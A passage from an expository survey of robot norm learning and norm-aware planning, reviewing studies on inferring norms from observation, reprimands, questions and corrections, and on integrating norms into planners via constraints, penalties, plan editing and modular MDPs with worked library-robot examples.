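What people don't do is even harder to interpret. If a robot sees nobody eat in the library all morning, food may be banned, people may usually eat at noon, or nobody may have brought anything to eat. Suppose one visitor in twenty would eat if there were no ban. Without a ban, the chance that 100 visitors in a row eat nothing is then 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the robot has good reason to suspect one. If only one in a thousand would eat, the chance is about 90%, and the robot learns almost nothing from seeing nobody eat. The right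 conclusion therefore depends on how many visitors would eat without a ban, which the robot can't see.

This problem is worst for prohibitions. Malle and colleagues point out that a community that follows its norms will rarely break a prohibition, so an observer has few violations to learn from. A robot in a library sees nobody tear pages out of books and nobody juggle, so it can't tell from watching that only tearing pages would cause an outcry.

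Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity by always choosing the strictest reading. Their learner watches others carry out a task. If they always take the same action in a given state, the learner treats it as required. If they take different actions there, it treats all of those as permitted. It treats anything it has never seen as forbidden until someone tells it otherwise or it sees evidence to the contrary.

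They tested this in a simulated supermarket, a grid of 437 squares. The learner studied 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets and found a required action for 278 (80%) of the 349 squares that a shopper could enter and that weren't at the goal. With so few decisions left, it could reach the baskets nearly every time from the start, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well. It also broke no norms while practising. An ordinary learner practising a complete shopping trip sometimes broke them more than 50 times in one early run.

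These advantages matter for a robot that has to practise among people, but most of the 278 "requirements" are instructions like stepping north from a certain square, which shoppers don't demand of one another. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner classes as required may only be the best one available, and that a "forbidden" one may only be worse. This is likely because the demonstrator was a software agent trained with a penalty of 1 point for every time step and 50 for every norm violation. The time penalty favoured short routes, and the learner treated the steps along those routes as requirements.

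A second procedure looks for more general norms. It compares complete shopping trips, finds the places that all the shoppers visited, and records what changed from one place to the next. From two trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce, it derived four requirements: get a basket, put food in it, pay, and go to the exit. Paying for what one takes is a norm, but these two shoppers put food in a basket because they had come to buy it. A customer who finds nothing she wants may leave without any food. The method would need an example of such a trip before it could drop the requirement to put food in the basket.

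Both procedures also assume that every action succeeds. If somebody bumps into the robot, it may end up in a state that no demonstrator visited, where every available action is forbidden.

### Inferring a norm from what people give up

The library example suggests another approach, in which the robot estimates what people would do without a norm. It could then tell when their restraint is evidence of one. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built simulated agents that reason this way. The agents live by gathering apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some of the land is marked as one agent's territory, but nothing physically stops the others from picking apples there.

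A newcomer starts with a list of possible norms and a low belief in each. One norm might forbid taking apples from another agent's territory, and another might require agents to pay whoever cleans the river within 30 time steps. When another agent acts, the newcomer calculates how likely that action would be with and without each norm, assuming the agent pursues its own interests. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise or lower its belief in that norm.

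Some made-up numbers show how fast this can work. Suppose an agent that wants apples would walk past a ripe one on a neighbour's land with probability 0.95 if there were a norm against taking it, and 0.1 if there were not. The newcomer starts with a 5% belief in the norm. After it sees one such agent walk past an apple, its belief rises to 33%. After it sees a second do the same, its belief rises to 83%. If the two agents had no use for apples, they would probably have walked past anyway, and the belief would hardly have changed.

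The newcomers in the simulation learned norms about shared resources and about paying for useful work. Oldenburg and Tan report that the newcomers needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms by trial and error from sanctions. Much of this speed comes from what Oldenburg and Tan call shared normativity, the newcomer's assumption that everyone else follows the same norms and knows them for certain. This assumption lets the newcomer pool its observations of all the agents without working out what each one believes.

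The assumption fails where two communities share a room, such as schoolchildren and pensioners in a library. The newcomers also see every action and have a reasonably accurate model of how the other agents behave, whereas a robot among people doesn't know who is hungry. The robot can also only choose between the explanations on its list. If the apples on the neighbour's land were sour, and the robot's model of what people want didn't include taste, it would conclude that there was a norm against picking them.

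### Learning from other people's reprimands

A robot can tell a ban from a habit more directly by watching how people react. If a librarian walks over when someone opens a bag of crisps, the robot has evidence that eating is banned, and it doesn't need to know how many visitors were hungry. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current language models can learn from such scenes. In their simulation, a newcomer with an errand enters a café, a clothing store or another place where a hidden norm applies to everyone else. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one time step.

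Li and colleagues invented 50 arbitrary norms so that a language model couldn't recall them from its training data, as it could recall that people whisper in libraries. One community might insist on a particular exit door, and another on queueing in a zigzag. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and revise a written guess at the norm. It then runs new errands using its final guess, which it can no longer revise. It succeeds only if it finishes the errand without ever breaking the norm, and the researchers designed every errand so that the shortest route breaks it.

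Of seven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best succeeded 55.3% of the time. The models could sometimes change course after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned poorly from seeing others sanctioned or seeing others comply. Further training on the task did little to improve how they learned from others.

This combination is bad for a robot because, if it learns mainly from its own reprimands, it has to disturb a reading room to find out that the room should be quiet. But the score is hard to carry over to real places, because the simulation marks every violation immediately, publicly and without error, whereas many library users would put up with the crisps in silence. On the other hand, real norms are rarely as arbitrary as a zigzag queue, so a robot can usually start with a reasonable guess.

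### Asking before acting

A robot can avoid much of this guesswork by asking. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) tried this with Pepper, a humanoid robot that can talk. They drove it through ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each place, Pepper looked around with its camera, named the kind of room and let the experimenter correct it. It then asked the experimenter up to three yes-or-no questions about whether particular actions were permitted there. It picked these actions at random from a set of six, which included talking loudly, talking quietly, watching through its camera and moving around.

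Asking three questions took about ten seconds. After ten places, Pepper had asked 30 questions and had an entry for 24 of the 30 combinations of room and action. It learned, for example, that it was allowed to listen in a bathroom but not to watch. Asking let it learn this without offending anyone. A robot that learned by observation would have had trouble learning the same rule.

Ayub and Wagner store the answers as uncertainty intervals, which they take from Sarathy and colleagues but use differently. A single "yes" gives [1, 1] and a single "no" gives [0, 0], so Pepper was completely certain after one answer. When the experimenter forbade quiet talking in the first library and allowed it in the second, Pepper's interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The update formula described earlier can't produce this, because it never widens an interval. Widening makes some sense, since the robot now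 has evidence that libraries differ. But the same two answers in the opposite order would presumably give [0.5, 1], and there is no reason for the first library a robot visits to count more than the second.

The experiment shows that a robot can collect norms by asking, but it gives little evidence about whether the norms were right. The experimenter typed in all the answers, basing them on the results of earlier studies, and no librarian or teacher took part. For at least one classroom, the answer was that Pepper was not permitted to be quiet, which a teacher would be unlikely to say. Pepper also didn't act on the norms it had learned, which Ayub and Wagner left for later work.

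They set a limit of three questions because more would annoy people. Random questions were good enough for six actions and five kinds of room, but a robot with hundreds of actions would need to choose its questions. For example, it could ask about an action only when about to perform it, or start with the actions that had the widest intervals.

### Turning a correction into a rule

People also correct a robot without waiting for a question, and they rarely spell out everything they mean. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot should infer that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must leave the mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The reason matters most for the future because it applies to objects that nobody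 has mentioned yet.

Their system learns such rules from examples. When someone forbids an action on an object, the program starts with the broadest rule, which bans that action on everything. It then adds conditions, such as the object's colour, its position or whether someone owns it, to exclude as many allowed objects as possible while still covering the forbidden one. Suppose the robot may not throw away Casey's mug or Alexis's wallet but may throw away an empty can. "Don't throw away things that people own" fits all three examples. If the mug and the wallet are both red and the can isn't, "don't throw away red things" fits just as well, and the robot needs another example to choose between the two rules.

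A person can also state a rule outright. The program then assumes that the speaker may have left out details but didn't mean anything broader than what they said. "Don't touch my stuff" might mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it rarely means "don't touch anybody's stuff". So the program looks for a narrower version of the rule that agrees with the examples it already has.

Corrections can also be ambiguous because the robot may be wrong about who owns an object. If the robot already knows not to throw away people's belongings, and someone stops it from throwing away a block that it believes nobody owns, either the block has an owner or there is a second rule that the robot doesn't know. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to decide between the two. If the robot's rules agree with at least 90% of the instructions it has received, it keeps the rules and revises its belief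 about the owner. Otherwise it looks for a new rule.

They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks, some of which belonged to one of three simulated agents. The program had to learn three rules, one of them about colour. When it had complete information about ownership and what was allowed for each block, its rules predicted the right permissions 99.5% of the time. With instructions for only a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 78.7%. When ownership was also uncertain, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for a program that treated everything as allowed. In these harder conditions, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the real ones, even where their predictions were correct. They could therefore fail on new objects, though a person who noticed the mistake could tell the robot the correct rule.

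In another test, the program learned while clearing the blocks away. When told to throw away everything it was allowed to, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a program that learned nothing. Some of those mistakes would be attempts to throw away someone's belongings. Tan and colleagues let the robot do anything that no rule forbids, which leads to damage early on. Scheutz and Little instead forbid anything that the robot hasn't seen, so it can do very little. It seems sensible to use the strict default for actions that nobody can undo, such as throwing things away, and the permissive one for the rest.

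Tan and colleagues also filmed the system running on Baxter, a two-armed robot. After one reprimand from a user, the robot left all of her red blocks alone and refused to discard one of them for a second user. But it threw the block away when the second user claimed to own it, so a robot that learns from what people tell it also needs a way to decide whom to believe.

### Telling the robot what to do, or judging what it did

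In the Norm Learning Game, a person teaches a program by correcting its plans. The teacher can give *instruction*, by naming the right action, or *evaluation*, by saying only how good the proposed action was. If the robot has six actions to choose from, an instruction identifies the right one immediately, while a "no" leaves five possibilities. But evaluation requires less knowledge, since the teacher may recognise a mistake without knowing what the robot should have done instead.

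Many teaching systems accept only scores or only commands, but people seem to want to use both. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting and could choose either method at every step, and 89.5% of them used both. Their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it seemed to have learned. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that it also depended on how much people had come to trust the robot. So a robot that accepts only one method would force most people to teach in a way they wouldn't choose, though it wouldn't necessarily learn any worse.

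In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) built a learner that takes both instructions and evaluations. It moves around a grid of 50 coloured squares, where it has to reach a goal without entering prohibited rooms, and it learns how much reward to expect from each of five colours. When given an instruction, it adjusts these rewards to make the named action more likely. An evaluation is a number: a positive one makes the learner's last action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

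More instruction led to fewer violations, and more evaluation helped the learner reach the goal more often. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation looked like the best compromise, though the proportions made only a modest difference. All the teachers in this experiment were programs that chose between the two methods at random, so the result doesn't show what mix a nurse should use.

A more useful result is that the learner did badly when it misread what an evaluation referred to. Some simulated teachers judged only the learner's latest step, while others judged where its current way of behaving would lead in the long run. The learner always treated the score as a judgment of its latest step. With the second kind of teacher, it either reached the goal with many violations or committed few violations but rarely reached the goal, depending on how far ahead it planned. Human teachers may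 well mix the two kinds of evaluation. When a nurse tells a robot "not like that", she may mean the way it opened the door or its decision to visit the patient during rounds.

This learner ends up with a reward for each colour. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* similarly represents the norms of a context as a reward function. This representation is convenient for planning, but it brings back the problem of distinguishing a community's norms from one teacher's taste.

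*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents software designed to recognise social norms, act on them and learn them over time, partly with the help of a large language model. People who chatted with Nao, a small humanoid robot, found the conversations more positive and enjoyable, and trusted the robot more, when it ran this software than when it had no explicit awareness of norms. However, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad used computer simulations to study how the software adapts to the norms of different societies. In these simulations, it learned adequate behaviour from a relatively small amount of data. The participants' approval is therefore evidence that people like a robot that takes norms into account, but it does not show how they would respond to norms the robot had learned from the people it serves.

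Teachers may also contradict one another, which none of the simulated teachers in the grid did. Suppose the day shift on a ward wants the robot to announce itself at every door and the night shift wants it to enter silently. The update formula would combine their feedback into an interval near the middle, which would describe neither shift. Malle and colleagues want the Norm Learning Game to compare feedback from all its teachers, flag conflicts and ask for clarification. The robot might then need only one question to learn that the ward has two norm sets, one for each shift.

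## How does a norm set change a robot's plan?

Suppose a library robot has to deliver a book. The short route takes 6 steps and crosses a reading room, where the robot's wheels are noisy. The other route takes 10 steps and avoids the room. The robot earns 20 points for the delivery and loses 1 point for each step, so a planner without norms will always choose the short route, which scores 14 points instead of 10.

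This robot has some evidence of a norm against noise in the reading room. Its uncertainty interval for the norm is [0.3, 0.6], and the norm's force is 0.8 (omitting the minus sign that marks a prohibition). Whether the robot still crosses depends on how its builders connect the norm to the planner.

Telling a planner about a norm does not ensure that it will comply. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark of unspoken social norms, found that current planners often finish a task without building the relevant norm into the plan. Even with a specific cue about the norm, they complied in only 63.8% of trials, and they both complied and reached the goal in only 50.6%.

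### The 2020 sketch

Malle and colleagues outline a planner in the second half of their 2020 paper. They argue that an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) is selfish and depends only on the present state, whereas people favour what others before them have done. Adding everyone's past conduct to the state would make the model too large to solve, so they want norms to give value to actions directly.

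The planner then needs a common scale for norms and efficiency, because going round takes four extra steps and crossing breaks a norm. Malle and colleagues prefer to treat efficiency as one more norm, "Be efficient", with a force of perhaps 0.3. The planner then looks for a way to reach the goal with the lowest total penalty for violations, and community members teach it how much speed matters compared with politeness. Malle and colleagues advise against using reward as the scale, with a negative number for noise in the same units as the steps. A designer can measure the time or energy a robot saves, and a saved kilowatt-hour is worth the same tomorrow, but the value of keeping a norm is harder to observe and may change.

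This scheme penalizes the robot for breaking a prohibition or neglecting a prescription but doesn't reward it for complying. If it did, the robot would collect endless rewards for things it isn't doing, such as crashing into each object it passes.

The sketch leaves out how to add up violations, and the paper doesn't give a rule for this, though the robot's choice depends on it. If a slow delivery counts as one violation of "Be efficient", the penalty is 0.3 for going round and 0.8 for crossing, so the robot goes round, even if the detour takes an hour. If each of the four extra steps counts as a violation, the penalty for going round is 1.2. That is more than the penalty for breaking the strongest possible prohibition, so the robot crosses no matter how much the readers object.

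Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot might have to consult a supervisor before trading norms against each other when a norm's force is below a threshold such as 0.5. It is unclear how this applies to prohibitions, which are negative on their scale. Taken literally, the robot would have to consult its supervisor about every prohibition but not about the strongest prescriptions.

They also propose a separate MDP for each context, with a higher-level model that links the MDPs as the robot moves between contexts, such as from a hallway to a patient's room. But they don't report a working planner. The existing mechanisms come mostly from other groups and differ in how they treat the reading room.

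### Prohibitions remove options, prescriptions add goals

Malle and colleagues point out that a single prescription is enough to specify what an agent should do, while a prohibition only rules out a course of action. Oldenburg and Tan built this difference into the planner of their apple-gathering agents.

A prohibition can be defined by an action and its effect. For example, an agent may not move to a square that has apples and lies in someone else's territory. A prescription, or obligation, can be defined by a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, when a river is more than 30% polluted, agents in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 time steps.

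While no prescription is active, an agent plans for its own reward and counts each broken prohibition as a penalty. When a prescription is triggered, the agent sets that plan aside and makes the result the prescription requires its new goal. The penalties for breaking prohibitions still apply while it pursues that goal. If several prescriptions become active, the agent handles them in the order they were triggered.

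Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that the distinction between prohibitions and prescriptions isn't fundamental, because a designer can turn either into the other by negation. Requiring cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps is the same as forbidding them to leave it dirty for longer. In practice, however, a planner can check a prohibition one step at a time, but it has to check a prescription against the whole plan, because no single step breaks the duty to clean the river. An agent that stands still all day breaks no prohibition, but it fails to clean the river. Deleting bad plans doesn't help if the planner never produces a plan that includes cleaning, so the planner needs cleaning as a goal.

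Switching goals like this keeps planning fast but makes the agents short-sighted. While gathering apples, they ignore prescriptions that might become active later. A cleaner that wanders 25 steps from the river will miss the deadline if its prescription becomes active then, even though it could have picked apples closer to the river.

### Removing forbidden plans

A hard constraint is the simplest way to enforce a prohibition. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, a program that answers questions about what its users like and dislike. SocialBot can carry out a plan only if all the plan's preconditions are true. If someone asks about a user named Karli, one precondition is that Karli permits sharing that information with the person asking. SocialBot treats sharing as forbidden until a user permits it, a strict default like that of Scheutz and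 Little's supermarket learner.

In the library, a hard constraint rules out the 6-step route through the reading room, so the robot takes the 10-step route, however valuable the delivery is. If the reading room were the only way through, the robot would not deliver the book. A hospital robot with a similar rule would not deliver medicine if its only route were forbidden.

Malle and colleagues raise a different objection, to planners that ignore all states that would violate a norm. This approach only works if the robot knows what states its actions lead to. If it doesn't, it may be paralysed or make many mistakes. For example, a robot that has never pushed a certain door can't tell whether the door will slam. Malle and colleagues answer that norms apply to actions, so a robot can follow a norm without knowing the outcome. That works for "knock before entering", but less well for a norm against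 noise, because the robot still has to predict which of its actions will be loud.

A plan can also satisfy a hard constraint and still look like a violation. In an example from *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance* (2021), a robot has to deliver a package and return, and it may not cross a certain area while carrying the package. Its most efficient permissible plan avoids the area on the way out and crosses it empty on the way back. Someone who sees only part of the trip can't tell this from the forbidden plan, which crosses the area with the package and avoids it on the way back. The observer might lose trust in the robot or step in to stop it. The proposed solution is for the robot to choose plans that are recognisably permissible, which may be less efficient.

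### Charging for violations

A norm penalty lowers a forbidden plan's ranking but doesn't rule the plan out. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses penalties for a simulated self-driving car. The car gets 1 point for driving less than 10 miles per hour over the speed limit, 2 for driving 10 to 19 over, and 3 for anything faster. It also gets 2 points for rolling through a stop sign and 3 for failing to stop for crossing pedestrians. When the car can't comply fully, for instance in an emergency, the planner can still choose the plan with the fewest points.

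When points are added up, several small breaches can outweigh a serious one, as with the words for norm strength. With these figures, rolling through two stop signs scores worse than driving on while pedestrians cross, though the paper later refines the penalty for pedestrians.

A robot that is unsure whether a norm exists can scale the penalty by its belief. Oldenburg and Tan define an agent's adjusted reward this way. For a single norm, the formula comes to

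adjusted reward = task reward − (belief that the norm holds × cost of breaking it)

For the library robot, let breaking the norm count 8 points against a plan, which is 10 times the norm's force. The factor of 10 converts force into the points that the planner uses for steps. Before any penalty, crossing is 4 points better than going round, so the robot will go round if the penalty is more than 4. The belief is an interval, [0.3, 0.6], so the designer has to decide which number to use.

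| How the planner uses the interval | Penalty | Value of crossing | Value of going round | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 0 | 14 | 10 | crosses |
| Midpoint, 0.45 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 10 | crosses |
| Upper bound, 0.6 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 10 | goes round |
| Hard constraint if the lower bound is at least 0.5 | none | 14 | 10 | crosses |

The robot's evidence is the same in every row. Using the upper bound is cautious because it treats undecided evidence as evidence for the norm. But a new robot has an interval of [0, 1] for every norm it has no evidence about, so it would receive the full penalty for breaking norms that may not exist. The hard constraint has the opposite weakness, because it has no effect when the lower bound is 0.49. At 0.5, it rules out crossing, however bad the alternatives are.

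The agents in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation don't calculate the full expected penalty either, because they would have to weigh every possible set of norms. They can instead obey any norm whose probability exceeds a threshold, or draw a set of norms at random according to their beliefs, follow it for a while and then draw again. Oldenburg and Tan suggest thresholds where violations have serious consequences and random draws where the agent still needs to explore. A library robot with a belief of 0.45 that drew anew before each delivery would go round on 45% of its trips and cross on the rest, so readers would find its route hard to predict.

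The robot's decision depends on the factor of 10 as much as on the evidence. With a factor of 8, the upper bound gives a penalty of 3.84 and the robot crosses. With a factor of 12, even the midpoint gives 4.32 and the robot goes round. None of the surveys described earlier measures this factor, because they measure how strongly people insist on a norm, not how much delay they would accept to keep it. A library could ask its readers how long a detour the robot should make for the sake of quiet.

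The value of the delivery did not affect the choice of route, because the robot delivers the book either way. It would matter if the only route went through the reading room. Crossing would then be worth 20 − 6 − 8 = 6 points even if the robot were certain of the norm, which is better than not delivering. With a penalty, the robot would therefore break the norm to deliver an ordinary library book, whereas the hard constraint would stop it from crossing even in an emergency.

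In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid trading norms against task rewards. Their planner gives each norm a weight and first finds the lowest weighted total of violations the robot can achieve. It then restricts the robot to actions that achieve this minimum. When every plan breaks some norm, the robot takes the least bad one, whereas a hard constraint would leave it with no plan. When some plan breaks no norm, the robot takes it, however long the detour. If a designer scaled the weights by the robot's beliefs, even a 1% belief in the noise norm would make the robot take the detour.

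A robot that learns by trial and error can keep violations separate from rewards too. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a learner by Neufeld that separately estimates the reward it can expect and the number of violations for each action in each state. With a single combined score, a designer couldn't tell whether a plan scored badly because it was slow or rude.

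### Editing a finished plan

Another approach is to have an ordinary planner produce a plan and then change it. Ribino and Lodato (2018) describe a robot that has to collect a packet from a post office. It has three norms: greet people it meets, say "I'm sorry" after bumping into someone, and give up its seat to an elderly person. On the way, the robot bumps into somebody, so it adds an apology to its plan. At the post office, it sits on a free chair. When an elderly person comes in, it changes the plan again and gives up the seat.

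Ribino, Lodato and Infantino set out the method behind this kind of behaviour in *Handling robot sociality* (2018) and tested it on a simulated Nao robot. Each norm serves a value, such as politeness, and has a condition that activates it. The program builds a new goal from all the active norms for a value. The goal includes whatever these norms mark as desirable and the absence of whatever they mark as undesirable. The robot then plans for the new goal.

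The robot can also drop a value. When it follows a norm, it forms an expectation, for example that a person it greets will greet it back. Each time an expectation isn't met in time, a counter drops by one, and at zero the robot abandons the value along with every norm that serves it. Ribino and colleagues base this rule on Bicchieri's definition of a norm. But people who don't return a greeting may still give up their seats. A few distracted customers who ignored the robot's greetings could lead it to keep its chair when an elderly person needed one.

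*Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots* (Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot whose plans are edited automatically and whose norms are kept separate from its task. The robot has no arms and has to carry printouts to a room behind a closed door. Its planner produces five steps: go to the printer, have a person load the paper, go to the door, have a person open it, and pass through.

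A second program then adds social actions before, after or alongside these steps. It has general norms, such as "if you need help and nobody is close, approach someone" and "if you have received help, say thank you". It also has a list that links these norms to the task by specifying that the robot needs help before the paper is loaded and has received help afterwards. Added actions can trigger further ones. Approaching a person means meeting them, so the program adds a greeting, a "please" and an explanation of why the robot needs help. It also adds interruptions, so the robot stops driving when the corridor is crowded and continues later.

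In its executable form, the plan grew from 12 actions to 34. Writing and maintaining such plans by hand would be tedious. With this method, a designer can switch a norm on or off without changing the task. The designer can also reuse the norms for another task, although someone has to write a new list of links. Carlucci and colleagues assume that the links form no loops, because a norm that eventually triggered itself could keep the program adding actions forever.

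Carlucci and colleagues tried the system 70 times on people passing through their department. The robot completed its task with human help in 42% of the runs, and in another 42% people didn't answer its request. They used various combinations of norms but didn't compare how well each one worked, so the figures don't show whether saying "please" helped. They say that measuring this wasn't their aim.

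Editing is limited because the planner chooses its route before the norms are applied. In the library, it would choose the 6-step route every time. An editor could then add an apology to the readers or slow the robot down, but it wouldn't find the quiet route around the room. Editing therefore suits norms about how to do something, such as greeting and thanking. If a norm might change which plan is best, the planner has to use it during the search.

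Some systems replan when the robot violates a norm. *EvoPlan* (2026) uses logs of earlier robot trips to derive a constraint on conduct, such as stopping at red lights or keeping a distance from pedestrians. A monitor checks the robot's measured movements against this constraint as it travels, and a violation triggers a new plan. This lets the robot respond to people the planner didn't know about. But the monitor detects violations only after they happen, so the robot may pass too close to one pedestrian before it plans a wider path around the next.

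### Norms about order, place and role

Many norms concern when something happens or who does it. In some shops, customers pay before they take the goods, and a librarian may call out in situations where a reader may not. A penalty on single actions can't express these norms unless the planner also tracks the order of events and each agent's role.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, in *Too Cool for School* (2014), link a robot's actions to situations that last for a period of time. Their robot has to fetch a boy called Tom for lessons in a children's hospital. If Tom's roommate is awake, the robot speaks to Tom. While the roommate is asleep, the social context is "silent", so the robot beeps for attention and shows its message on a screen. Both versions of the request serve the same goal, but each requires a different context, so the planner can use only the one that fits.

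The experiment consisted of two trials with a real robot, and the experimenter typed in the sensor values. In the first trial, the robot played a recorded sound in place of speech, so it made a noise in both trials. The planner switched between the two versions of the request as intended, but the trials didn't test whether the robot could detect a sleeping child or whether the beep would have woken him.

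Four years later, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) generalised this in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* with what they call institutions. An institution is a kind of social activity, such as trading or playing football, described by its roles, actions, objects and norms. The norms use a small vocabulary. "Must" requires an action, "must not" forbids it, "at" specifies where it happens, "use" specifies the object, and "before" specifies the order of actions. Norms can also limit how many agents have a role, such as one goalkeeper per team.

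None of this is specific to a particular robot, so a separate mapping assigns roles to agents, institutional actions to things the agents can physically do, and institutional objects to real ones. For children playing football in a meadow, two trees might count as the goal. Before planning, the program checks that every agent can do what its role requires.

The program treats a plan as a trajectory, a record of what each agent and object does at each moment. Each norm stands for the set of all trajectories that comply with it, and an acceptable plan must belong to all of these sets. In one example, a Nao robot buys a battery from a woman called Sally. The robot must pay first, and Sally must then hand over the goods. The trajectory passes if she takes the cash and gives back a battery, but fails if she gives back cash, because the norms specify what counts as goods.

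These are hard constraints on the whole plan, and their exact wording matters. The formal definition of "before" requires every payment to come before every receipt of goods. A robot that bought one battery and then paid for a second would break this norm, although this is normal behaviour in a shop. Tomic and colleagues present their definitions as examples that a designer can make more specific.

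They also used the method for a game in which a catcher chases a runner, who visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each one. One of their two robots could follow another agent but couldn't drive to a chosen spot, so it could only be the catcher. After the two robots had played, the researchers replaced the runner with a child by changing one role assignment, without changing the norms.

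Each agent can have only one role in an institution. Tomic and colleagues also leave open how institutions combine, for example when a game takes place in a school whose own norms still apply. A hospital robot would often face this problem, since it might be both a courier and a visitor in the same room.

### One small model for each combination of norms

A planner that uses penalties in an MDP scales poorly if each state records which norms are active, which is the obvious method. Ten norms, each active or inactive, have 2¹⁰ or 1,024 combinations, so the model for a building with 400 positions can have 409,600 states.

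Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* (2018), propose a modular normative MDP, which replaces one large model with many small ones, most of which contain only one or two norms. The design relies on the idea that norms depend strongly on context, for which they cite Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's study of changing contexts.

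The method starts with an MDP for the task alone, with no norms and a reward R₀ for each step. For each norm, it then makes a copy of this MDP with the reward

Rᵢ = R₀ + Bᵢ

where Bᵢ is zero if the step complies with the norm and negative if it violates it. In the library, a step normally has R₀ = −1. If entering the reading room carries a penalty of 3.6, that step has Rᵢ = −1 − 3.6 = −4.6.

The method next looks for norms that can be active at the same time and makes a further copy for each such combination, with the penalties of all its norms. If two norms contradict each other, the one with the higher priority counts. The program then solves every model in advance with the standard equation

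Vᵢ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

The value of a state s is the highest expected return that any action a can achieve from there. For each action, this return is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. The factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Solving the equation gives the best action in each state under those norms. While moving, the robot only has to determine which norms are active, look up the matching model and take the action listed there.

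If only six pairs of the ten norms overlap, and no three do, the program needs one model without norms, ten with a single norm and six with a pair. That makes 17 models of 400 states each, or 6,800 states. When a norm changes, the program recalculates only the models that contain it. The published procedure still checks all 1,024 combinations to find the 17 it needs. With 50 norms there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations, but a programmer can avoid checking them all by skipping any that include two norms known not to overlap.

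Small models can make a robot go back and forth. Suppose the library robot has become certain of the norm against noise, so the penalty is the full 8 points. At the start, the norm isn't active, so the robot plans with the model without norms and takes the 6-step route. After one step, the norm becomes active. Continuing would now lose the robot 13 points, 5 for the remaining steps and 8 for the penalty, while turning back and taking the long route would lose it 11, so it turns back. Once it reaches the start, it uses the model without norms again and heads back toward the reading room.

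The robot detects such loops by checking whether it is repeating an action in the same state. If so, it switches to a model that contains all the norms involved in the loop. Here that is the model with the noise norm, under which the robot takes the long route from the beginning. According to Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, this guarantees that the robot won't fall into the same loop again.

Loops can also arise between norms that apply in different places, and the repair doesn't cover these loops because the procedure builds combined models only for norms that overlap. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues say that the robot uses a model calculated in advance, but none would exist for these norms. The builder would have to add more models, and so lose some of the saving, or let the robot calculate one when it gets stuck. The check can also give false alarms, because a robot that repeats the same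 action in the same state may be doing the right thing, such as waiting for a reader to move her chair.

Even without a loop, a robot may take a poor route. In one traffic simulation, a car drove towards one highway, then turned round and took another, because its model didn't include the first highway's direction norm.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues compared the two methods in 50 trials with randomly generated tasks and norms. The computing time for the single large model grew exponentially with the number of norms, and above 20 norms their machine, with 128 gigabytes of memory, couldn't compute the model. The time for the small models grew much more slowly. For example, if at most two norms are active together, going from 10 norms to 20 roughly quadruples the time, whereas the number of combinations in the large model increases about a thousandfold. In the master's thesis *A Computational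 Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (2019), Krishnamoorthy describes the improvement as orders of magnitude.

The modular planner earned slightly less reward than the full one, possibly because of loops. A planner that ignored norms fell far behind as the number of norms grew. This result follows from the scoring, which subtracts a penalty for each violation. The trials measured computation in artificial worlds, so they don't show how much computation a builder would save with the norms of a real ward.

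The method reduces the number of models less when more norms can be active together, and if all of them can, it is the same as the full model. A norm about noise applies in one room, but norms about greeting people, giving way to them and answering their questions can apply anywhere. Suppose six of the ten norms each apply in a separate room and the other four can be active anywhere, in any combination. The program would then need 7 × 16 = 112 models, and each additional norm that can be active anywhere would double that number.

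## How does a robot tell which norms apply where it is?

The planners described so far work from a list of active norms. *Norm activation* is the step that produces this list by using features of the situation to determine which norms are relevant. A robot can get this step wrong even if its norm base is complete and accurate. Suppose a library robot has a norm against interrupting meetings. It reaches a study room where four people are meeting around a table, classifies them as students working separately, and goes in to collect returned books. The norm has no effect because the robot didn't recognise the meeting.

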